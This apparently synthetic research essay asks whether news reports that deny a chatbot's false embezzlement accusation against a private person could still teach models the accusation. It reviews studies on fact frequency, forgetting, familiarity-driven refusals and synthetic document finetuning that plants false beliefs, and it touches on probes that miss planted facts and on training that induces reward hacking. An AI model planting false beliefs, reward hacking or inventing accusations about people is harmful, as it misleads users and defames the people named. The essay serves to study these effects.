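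Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in a newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. Across 28 relations in Olmo 3, they found a correlation of 0.46 with the co-occurrence count and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. They counted whole documents and scored the formula by whether it reproduced the model's own answer, so the two studies may disagree because of their methods. Until someone repeats both analyses on the same model, it is uncertain whether the pairing of two terms matters more than the frequency of each.

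Rohweder and colleagues also found that the model seemed to identify some people mainly by the last part of their name. Among the words it was primed to produce about the actor Barry Sobel, "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" ranked near the top, which the researchers trace to a rabbi named Henry Sobel. If this is common, coverage of Ida Quellmarsh could affect answers about a relative who shares her unusual surname, and a count of her full name would not show this effect.

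Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recall directly in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that contained both the subject and object of each fact. The logarithm of that count correlated with the probability of a correct answer at r = 0.93. The relationship was already strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the training they examined.

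This is the strongest correlation in any of these studies, but it describes an average tendency and is less useful for predicting a single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English this cut-off was 108, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts anyway, so always predicting success would have worked almost as well. The result therefore doesn't show that 108 articles are enough to fix a claim in a model. In other languages, the model also recalled hundreds of facts that were rare in the training text for those languages, apparently because it had learned them in English. English coverage could therefore influence answers in German about someone like Bernklau, although most of the facts that carried over were of a kind with few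 possible answers, such as which continent a place is on.

Searching for names as strings of letters misses indirect mentions such as "he" or "the accountant". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia labelled to show whom or what each mention referred to. The number of passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one, or how often people visited the subject's page. Even so, between checkpoints, the largest model learned some facts that had come up ten times or fewer and forgot some that had come up more than a thousand times. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had slightly more passages that gave both the subject and the answer by name, as a news story about an accusation usually does.

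They also tested how easily a sentence in the prompt could override what a model had learned. They wrote "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether the model continued with Rome. It did so less often when the original pair, here France and Paris, appeared frequently in the training text. A chatbot with web search might similarly struggle to use a retrieved denial if its model had trained on hundreds of articles linking the name to the crime. The comparison isn't exact, because these prompts replaced one answer with another and a denial offers no replacement.

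All of these thresholds come from models much smaller than current chatbots. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that, across 38 models including closed ones, recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with both model size and how well the training data covers the topic. Bigger models recalled references on rarer topics, so coverage too thin to affect OLMo might be enough to affect a commercial model. But *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models learned little from further training about names that were rare in their earlier training data, and Quellmarsh starts out as such a name.

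### Learning a word pair without learning the fact

A model could learn that "embezzlement" tends to follow "Quellmarsh" without learning anything about what she did. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two kinds of learning. They invented countries, their capitals and the animal each capital was famous for, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then finetuned three existing models on two versions of a text about these facts.

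One version stated each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other version stated each fact only indirectly. It gave several cities, including decoys, a colour each, and then said that the capital of Andoria had the colour green. Andoria appeared with the decoys as often as with Copperton, so a model could not find the capital by counting which names appeared together and had to use the colour.

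The researchers then compared probabilities in two ways:

comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have high values for both ratios. After training on the plain statements, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, meaning they gave Copperton about the same probability with or without "not" in the sentence. After training on the colour text, both ratios were high.

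Both versions produced near-perfect answers to simple questions, and the difference appeared when a question required reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Type of question | Trained on plain statements | Trained on colour text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
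| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two steps (from country to capital to animal) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The two kinds of learning also seemed to be in different parts of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Zhang and colleagues reset the finetuned weights a few layers at a time to see which abilities disappeared. Simple answers learned from the plain statements depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers always depended on the lowest third. When they reset the upper two thirds and trained on the plain statements again, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

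A model trained on articles that deny an accusation might learn only the word pair, or it might learn as a fact either that Quellmarsh embezzled money or that a chatbot falsely accused her. Nobody in this experiment trained on denials, but the negation ratio could tell these outcomes apart. Here the ratio would be the probability of "embezzlement" after "Quellmarsh was convicted of" divided by its probability after "Quellmarsh was never convicted of". It would be well above 1 if the model had learned the accusation, about 1 if it had learned only the word pair, and below 1 if it had learned the denial, because embezzlement is the crime that the articles clear her of. A high probability of "embezzlement" after her name is therefore not enough to show that a model treats the accusation as true.

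The three kinds of learning would cause different amounts of harm. A model that had learned only the word pair might well answer "embezzlement" when asked what Quellmarsh was convicted of, since the question assumes a conviction and the word fits. Going by the table, it would less reliably list her when asked for accountants convicted of embezzlement, or conclude that she should not handle a charity's accounts. A model that had learned the accusation as a fact would do all of these things. A model that had learned the denial as a fact could correct the person asking and reason that her record is clean.

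News articles resemble the plain statements much more than the colour text. They put the name and the crime side by side, and other newsrooms then reword the story, much as Zhang and colleagues reworded theirs ten times. This suggests that coverage would most easily teach the model to pair her name with the crime, without giving it a firm belief in either her guilt or her innocence. The card-game experiment by Tian and Rizoiu only partly fits this explanation. Their models mostly repeated the false claim without acting on it, but the small effect on their choices persisted after truthful corrections, so the false documents must have changed more than the models' tendency to produce certain words.

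The separation was also less sharp with real facts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using recent additions to Wikipedia, and Llama 3 answered 61.3% of the multi-step questions correctly after finetuning on the original statements and 74.6% after finetuning on the rewritten ones. They only finetuned existing models, and suggest that pretraining may succeed with common facts because it includes so many variations of them. Widespread and varied coverage might therefore teach a model more than the word pair, though it is unclear whether the model would learn the accusation or the denial.

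### Why true facts are a poor guide to denials

Nearly all the facts in these studies are true, or true within an invented world. Most come from reference sources such as Wikipedia, where a text that mentions both France and Paris can usually be counted as one that gives the capital. Merullo and colleagues rely on this when they count pairs of terms instead of statements, citing earlier work that found the substitution accurate. The substitution fails for a fabricated claim, because most documents that contain both terms were written to report that the claim is false. None of the studies compared text that affirmed a pair with text that denied it, although experiments on documents labelled false do make that comparison. Most of the studies also score an answer only as right or wrong, with no category for one that mentions the embezzlement in order to deny it.

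The closest example to a denied accusation is an error like the one about Bell Labs, where GPT-J wrongly asserted that Google owned Bell Labs, and the two names often appeared together. But the 5,167 documents that mention both presumably don't discuss whether Google owns Bell Labs. Every article about Quellmarsh would include an explicit denial, at least until someone reposts it without one, and we can't tell from counts of true facts how much difference that denial would make.

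## How repetition and a familiar name change what a model will say

Researchers can add text to a model's training and test the model before and after, which measures the text's effect more directly than word counts can. These experiments are relevant to two ways news coverage might change a model. Repeating a statement can make the model more likely to produce it. A name that appears more often might also become familiar enough that the model answers questions about the person that it would otherwise have declined.

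### What each exposure adds, and how it fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, adding 120 invented passages to the original data. GPT-4 wrote the passages, which describe things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, and 40 appeared only once. The repetitions came 100 training steps apart, and each step adjusted the weights once using about 4 million tokens of text.

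The researchers then tracked the log probability the model gave to a short phrase completing a sentence about the invented subject. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several parts of it.

The log probability jumped soon after each exposure and then sank until the next one. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones each added roughly the same amount, which multiplies the probability itself by a roughly constant factor. If each article doubled the probability of "embezzler" after Ida Quellmarsh's name, and none of the increase faded, ten articles would multiply it by about 1,000. The gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but they were no larger late in training than early.

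The fading followed a regular curve. Let R(t) be the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. Then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

In the larger model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. At a = 0.2, the model loses 20 percentage points of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another 20 by step 1,000, so most of the loss comes early. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than rewritten ones, but the model generally forgot them faster, and both ended at a similar level.

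Extending this line to zero shows when the gain would disappear. For the larger model, that was after a further 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the kind of test sentence. Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why models fail to learn rare facts. If each mention of a fact comes after the gain from the last one has gone, the gains never add up, however long training lasts.

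We can roughly estimate what this could mean for Quellmarsh by assuming that her coverage is spread evenly through 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text. We also assume that the model forgets rewritten passages at the rate measured in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo a third of the way through the training studied.

| Articles about her | Average gap between articles | Gain left at the next article, original wording | Gain left at the next article, paraphrase |
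|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 490 billion tokens | none | none |
| 300 | 20 billion tokens | 23% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 2 billion tokens | 44% | 38% |

On these figures, a local story would have a lasting effect only if some of its articles came near the end of training. The effect of a story with 300 articles would build up slowly. The top two rows are the least certain, because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest. The amount of text in each training step also matters a great deal. With steps one sixteenth the size, the projected gain ran out after only 2 to 9 billion tokens, so the effect of even 300 articles would not build up.

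The passages about Mars all presented their contents as true, so this experiment didn't test whether an accusation or its denial would have more effect. The denial may be at a disadvantage, though, because the models gained least on test sentences that required combining several parts of a passage. If a news story has the accusation in its headline and the explanation of the chatbot's error three paragraphs later, a model may need fewer articles to learn the accusation than to learn the correction. Very wide coverage might narrow the difference, because what the models did learn by combining sentences tended to fade more slowly.

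Chang and colleagues also measured only probabilities, not what the models wrote. A phrase can become a thousand times more likely and still be too unlikely to appear in an answer.

### False statements that compete with true ones

Nothing in the training text contradicted the claims about the government of Mars. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested what happens when a falsehood contradicts something the model has already learned. The researchers continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on text that restated the answers to 52 general-knowledge questions in the style of news, encyclopedias, social media, forums and academic writing. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The researchers varied how many of the texts gave the wrong answer.

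| Share of texts giving the wrong answer | Wrong answers from the trained models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of responses typically matched neither answer, and this share changed little with the dose, so the false texts mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than making the models vaguer. Models tended to prefer the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch within a short one. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Asking about the same facts in Russian produced more unclear answers and fewer of the planted ones.

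If most reports about Quellmarsh keep the denial and a tenth of the reposts drop it, her case looks most like the 10% row, which is fairly reassuring. But the comparison is loose. Churina and colleagues trained only on the 52 questions, which is far more concentrated exposure than any news story could get in ordinary pretraining, so the table is too pessimistic. However, a text stating that the cheetah is the fastest animal doesn't need to mention tigers, while an article clearing Quellmarsh has to mention embezzlement, so an accurate report might have part of the effect of a false one.

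The models' preferences shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones, so the results don't clearly support the idea that Quellmarsh is also worse off because the model knew nothing about her beforehand. However, all of the facts were general knowledge, and none concerned a private person.

### Several copies in one prompt

A chatbot that searches the web may put five versions of the same story into its input for a single question. This repetition can't accumulate or fade in the way Chang and colleagues describe, but it could still affect the answer.

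People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether models do the same. They instructed four small models to act as a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. In some runs it rated how true they were, and in others how important, interesting or positive. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings.

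The models reacted in four different ways:

| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Changes in the other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | +0.98 | smaller rises |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | +1.01 | rises, with importance up by 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +0.10 | falls |
| GPT-5-nano | no reliable change | repeated posts rated less interesting |

Only Gemma clearly showed the human pattern, in which repetition raises truth ratings more than other ratings. Qwen's ratings all rose, which looks more like a general preference for whatever had appeared before. Gemma's effect was also much stronger for statements it rated as doubtful. On the fitted line, a statement rated 2 when new would gain about 1.6 points from repetition, while one rated 6 would gain only about 0.1.

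The same five reposts in a chatbot's search results might therefore make one model more likely to accept an accusation and have no effect on another. The effect might also depend on the other search results, because differences between the surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues used posts that simply made a statement. But five reports that all call the accusation false would repeat the denial as often as the accusation, and a model like Gemma might come to rate the denial as truer too.

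### Why a model declines to answer

Often the best answer about an obscure person is "I don't know", and some models now give it regularly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge across a wide range of subjects, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Declining greatly reduced the number of false answers. Versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 of similar size both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions 30% of the time, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

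A simple rule describes when a model ought to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is better than 90%.

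Following this rule requires a good estimate of p for each question. Models seem to rely partly on whether they recognise the name, which is a cruder test. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at a time.

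One signal was active mostly on known names of all four kinds, and another mostly on unknown names. The "known" signal responded to the film title "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" signal to the invented title "20 Angry Men". Even the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" signal.

To test whether these signals influence the model's answers, the researchers changed them and asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every question when they strengthened the "unknown" signal, and far fewer when they altered the weights so that it could no longer produce that signal. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

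Brzezinka (2026) reported a stronger effect in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. Brzezinka identified a similar pattern of familiarity in Gemma 4 and added it to the model's activity while the model processed questions about unknown Polish names. The share of questions that the model declined fell from 73% to zero. The added pattern was enough to make the model answer, although it had no new information about any of the names.

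Ferrando and colleagues found their signals using the pretrained version of Gemma 2, before chat finetuning, and the same signals also worked in the chat version. They take this as evidence that finetuning taught the model to decline by building on its existing ability to recognize names. A chat model may therefore decline by default when asked about a name, unless it recognizes the name. That would matter for news coverage, because models are trained on news articles mainly during pretraining, when this recognition develops.

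### Whether coverage could replace a refusal with an accusation

These findings suggest that coverage could harm Quellmarsh even if every article includes the denial. Before the coverage, a cautious model responds that it does not recognise her name. Once the coverage has made her name familiar, the model answers instead, drawing on material that is mostly about embezzlement. No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence on a person in the news, so it remains an inference from separate results.

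Some evidence supports the first step, that more text about something makes it more familiar to a model. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" signal was more active on them, as expected if recognition comes from the training text. Brzezinka has the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. He measured how familiar 1,200 real Polish people and cities seemed to a model and compared this with how often people visited their Wikipedia pages. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 and 0.36 in a version with further pretraining on Polish text. For a Mistral model and its Polish version, it was 0.10 and 0.28.

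The extra text therefore made familiarity in the models match real popularity more closely. But it was a huge amount of text about a whole country, and the developers' finetuning may also have contributed. Matching popularity more closely is also different from making one particular name familiar. We can't use the comparison to estimate how many articles Quellmarsh would need.

A few mentions of a name might be enough to change what a model says about it. *HalluHard* (2026), another test of false answers, suggests that obscure but real things may usually leave some traces in the training text, while invented ones leave no consistent trace. If so, a model may be most likely to give false answers about a person whose name it has seen often enough to recognise but too rarely to have learned much about them. A woman known for a single news story would be one example.

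The model may also recognize her name in any question about her, but the coverage answers only a few of those questions. The articles would explain that a chatbot falsely accused her, but they would probably not include her birthday, where she studied or which charities she has worked for. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, the model should become more likely to answer the question about the accusation, but not the others. A model that relied on familiarity might become more likely to answer all of them. It could then correctly deny the embezzlement but still invent a former employer, perhaps one involved in a fraud scandal.

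Many models would not react this way, because they rarely decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that the internal activity of Polish models in the Bielik family distinguished familiar names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the models answered "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 responses. Such models have hardly any refusals for news coverage to remove, so coverage can change only which answer they give. The chatbot that first accused Quellmarsh evidently behaved like these models, at least on that occasion.

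Other pressures can also override the recognition. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that had no answer, either because nobody could know it or because the accompanying text omitted it. Just before each response, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal. The answer's lead was usually smaller or negative for unanswerable questions, which means the models had detected a difference. Even so, the answer scored at least as high as the refusal for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to parts of the early layers that favour answering and parts of the later layers that counteract them too weakly. The wording of the request probably matters too. In *HalluHard*, models refused short factual questions much more often than requests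 for long answers, so a client who asks for a profile of Quellmarsh may get a less cautious response than one who asks whether she has a criminal record.

### When more text supplies the right answer

More text about a subject also generally makes a model more accurate about it. Brzezinka had one Bielik model answer questions about people and places at different levels of popularity. It was right 6% of the time for the least visited tenth of Wikipedia pages and 68% for the most visited tenth. If coverage worked like ordinary publicity, the model would recognise Quellmarsh's name and also say something true about her.

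Kalai and colleagues' theorem about facts that appear only once points the same way. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number N of training examples. They then prove that, for facts with no pattern to them, a pretrained model almost certainly satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

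Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ again measures poor calibration. With a large training text and many possible wrong answers, the terms after sr become small. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can come close to this minimum. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training text leaves out. If many facts appear only once, many others of the same kind probably don't appear at all, and a model has to guess those. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of the result as the claim that a calibrated model's rate of invention is roughly the share of facts missing from its training text.

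On this account, coverage should help Quellmarsh by supplying a missing answer many times. But the theorem describes averages over many questions, so it can't predict what happens to one person. It also assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that each fact has a single fixed wording. Under those assumptions, a denial is just another true answer. The theorem can't represent an article that prints a false accusation to reject it, or a repost that keeps only the accusation.

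Both effects could also occur in the same model. To distinguish them, researchers could pretrain one model with the coverage and another without it, then ask each whether Quellmarsh has a criminal record and when her birthday is, which none of the articles mentions. If the coverage had only made her name familiar, the model trained on it would decline both questions less often and get her birthday wrong. If the coverage had taught it the facts without affecting its caution, it would answer the question about her record correctly and still decline to guess her birthday.

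## Experiments that train models on documents labelled false

Most of the texts in these experiments, including Chang and colleagues' passages about Mars, presented their contents as true. Reports about a chatbot's error include a warning that the claim is false, so a closer test would train a model on false claims with such warnings. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran several such tests in *Believe It or Not*.

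Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to find a reliable way to plant false facts in a model. Safety researchers plant such facts to study how a model behaves in situations they cannot stage, such as when nothing it has learned suggests that anyone is testing it. A more capable model might notice that its training documents are false and disregard them, so Slocum's team added warnings to see whether the planting would still work.

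### Planting 24 false facts

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains an existing model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They tested 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by how strongly the model's earlier training contradicted each one.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | What the original training data contained |
|---|---|---|---|
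| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | News reports that contradict it |
| After cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing that contradicts it |

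The accusation against Ida Quellmarsh is most like the last class. It is plausible, and hardly any text exists that would contradict it.

For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In the Kansas description, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, rural turnout was unexpectedly high, and a six-week abortion ban took effect at once. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention these events, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The team mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on one fact at a time. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

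### How deep the false facts went

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as though the fact were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some earlier experiments with the method, warns that models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of tendencies that resemble belief. One kind of question is therefore not enough to test for belief, and Slocum and colleagues used many.

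Some tests measured how far a false fact affected a model's answers to related requests. One of the false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentions the false temperature, but all of the answers depend on it. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Except on some of the egregious facts, the trained models mostly answered in line with their training documents. They also did so in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English.

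This looks like a contradiction of Tian and Rizoiu, whose models repeated a false claim when asked but barely acted on it in a card game. The variety of the documents may partly explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on more varied documents, but much worse on questions that only indirectly involved the fact. Coverage of Quellmarsh would be closer to the paraphrases, since newsrooms mostly reword one story. It might change how a model answers questions about her record without much affecting whether it recommends her. The two studies also used different models, facts and tests, so variety is only one possible explanation.

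Other tests challenged the false facts directly. The researchers told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Most of the false facts persisted in all of these tests, and the trained models often defended them with details from the documents. The egregious facts were less likely to persist and sometimes gave inconsistent results. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

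Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the researchers extended the reasoning to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Outside evidence worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, correct account, the trained models gave far fewer false answers. Search could therefore correct a chatbot that had learned the accusation against Quellmarsh in training, provided the page it found was correct. But an untrained model accepted a false account from the same simulated search about as readily as the trained models accepted the correct one.

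Finally, the researchers examined the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. After the finetuning, an ordinary probe classified most of the planted facts as true and the real ones as false, except among the egregious facts. They then tried a stricter version on a smaller Llama model, in which they had planted 20 false and 20 true facts at once. They trained the probes on examples that included planted falsehoods, and always tested them on a topic left out of the training. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all of the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. A false claim about someone like Quellmarsh would thus be of the kind that is hardest to detect from inside the model. (AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites single facts in the weights, did poorly on nearly all of these tests.)

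The probability that the original model assigned to a false fact was a good predictor of how well training planted it. The researchers measured this probability with multiple-choice questions before this training, and it explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. This is worrying for anyone a chatbot has falsely accused, because the accusation was probable enough for at least one model to generate it, and it may be similarly probable for other models trained on much the same text.

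### Adding a notice that the document is false

Slocum and colleagues kept the same documents and added a warning at the top of each. The shorter warning said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. They also tried a more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

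| What the researchers added | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Short, long or conspicuous notice on each document | Lower for egregious facts, little or no change for the rest |
| Notice in training chats, in the user's message or in the reply | Lower for egregious facts, no change for the rest |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Prevented belief in egregious facts, and lowered belief a lot on the hardest test |
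| Instruction to pretend, in training chats | Prevented belief in all four classes of fact |

When asked directly whether one of these documents was trustworthy, the models cited the notice and answered that the document was false. Slocum and colleagues see two possible explanations. The models may not use their ability to recognize false documents during training, or they may recognize that a document is false and absorb its contents anyway.

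The way training works makes the first explanation plausible. The claim that Kansas voters approved the amendment still follows the notice, and training raises the probability of those words whatever comes before them. A model could in principle learn that the claim belongs only in documents with such a notice. But nothing else in the finetuning data described the Kansas vote correctly, so training would not have penalized a model that ignored the notice.

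By contrast, the model answered correctly after the researchers trained it to pretend that the false account was true. They trained it on chats that each began with a message giving the false account, labelling it false, and telling the model to act as if it were true while talking to the user. They removed the message for the tests. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed something like a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary way of answering alone.

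There may be a simpler reason. A chat model that is given the false account and told to follow it will already give the false answer, so training has little to correct and hardly changes the weights. The longer notice also summarised the false account but had no such effect, so if this explanation is right, the instruction to follow the account must have made the false answers predictable. No experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

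Newspapers cannot use this result, because a correction that told readers to pretend Quellmarsh was an embezzler would be very odd. The instruction was also less effective in documents.

### How an ordinary news report differs

These results seem bad for Quellmarsh because the notices failed for the kind of plausible claim that a chatbot makes up about an obscure person, but the documents were quite unlike news reports. After the notice, each one asserted the false account for several hundred tokens without retracting it. The closest equivalent in a newspaper archive would be an old, mistaken story that the editors have left online under a correction.

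News reports about a chatbot's error attribute the claim to the chatbot and include a denial in the headline, in the first paragraph and usually again in a quote from the person accused. The denial is often in the same sentence as the accusation. To predict the words of such an article well, a model has to use "falsely" and "the chatbot claimed", because they affect what comes next. An article with these words goes on to mention an apology from the company, a complaint and a lawyer, while an article about a real conviction goes on to mention sentencing and an appeal. The notices in the experiment gave the model no comparable help in predicting the words that followed.

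Slocum and colleagues also studied what made their documents effective. They began with documents that were vague, contradicted the false account in places, and contained obvious slips such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent and direct helped a great deal, but making them look more realistic helped much less. An article that denies the accusation directly contradicts it, so it ought to be a poor way to teach it. The finding might even help Quellmarsh, since hundreds of articles would consistently report that a chatbot had wrongly accused her.

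Texts that only discuss a behaviour can still change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed, but did not demonstrate, the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Some documents made the trained models reward hack more, and others made them do it less. These results are preliminary and concern a habit rather than a fact about a person, but they make it hard to assume that a report merely describing an accusation has no effect.

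The timing also differed, because Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chat model and tested it immediately, whereas news reports enter during pretraining and much more training follows. Wei and colleagues found that models could lose information that appeared only early in pretraining.

### What 300 articles amount to

Slocum and colleagues repeated the finetuning with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the larger sets made the most difference for the egregious facts. Suppose the 300 articles about Quellmarsh are also about 500 tokens long and end up in a training set the size of Olmo 3's.

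| | Documents about the claim | Tokens about the claim | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, where belief emerged | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 5 million | about half |
| Finetuning, full set | 40,000 | 20 million | about half |
| Coverage of Quellmarsh in pretraining | 300 | 150,000 | 0.0000025% |

The coverage is 7 to 33 times too small when measured by number of documents, and it is smaller than even the lowest dose in the experiment. It is about 20 million times too small when measured by its share of the text.

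The second comparison can't be the right one, because models could not learn facts about individual people if each claim had to make up about half of the training text. Wei and colleagues' models memorised personal details that made up a minute share of their training text.

The number of documents is a better guide, but it may be too low or too high for pretraining. In the finetuning runs, a document about the false fact came up in nearly every training step, so the model had little time to forget. By Chang and colleagues' figures, a model that saw 300 articles scattered through pretraining would lose most of the gain from each one before it saw the next. This suggests that pretraining needs more documents than finetuning does.

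However, the accusation against Quellmarsh might need fewer documents because, unlike most of the planted facts, it has almost no existing knowledge to displace. Repetition could also increase the effect of 300 articles. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on as few as 2,000 different documents, repeating them to match the amount of training done on 40,000. This worked about as well for the more plausible facts, but belief in one egregious fact, an invented custom among programmers, fell from 80% to 50%. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, got good results at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with about 9,600 longer documents, totalling 20.5 million tokens. In several of their experiments, three passes over a smaller set changed the model's behaviour more than a single pass over a larger one. A developer who repeats well-written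 pages during pretraining would in effect raise the number of articles.

And the thresholds are for documents that assert the claim. Nobody can say from these figures how many denials it would take to teach a model the accusation, or whether any number would. They also measure belief, which is a lot to ask. A model might start to associate Quellmarsh's name with embezzlement well before it behaved as though she were guilty. My best guess from the arithmetic, if the reader will allow a guess, would be

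 that 300 denials are too few to make a large model assert the accusation, and that this would still hold if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

### A topic that comes up uninvited

Training on documents about one subject can also make a model bring up that subject. One of the planted facts was that an advisory committee of the FDA, the American drug regulator, had unanimously backed a drug called Relyvrio for the nerve disease ALS. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on documents about this planted fact, it could bring up Relyvrio in reply to a general question about how the FDA assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases, and even in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

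The researchers counted these mentions whether or not they were accurate, so they were measuring association rather than assertion. They also told the models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some named the planted topic. When the researchers instead said the new information was true, the topic came up about as often. The topic was evidently prominent in the models without being marked as true or false.

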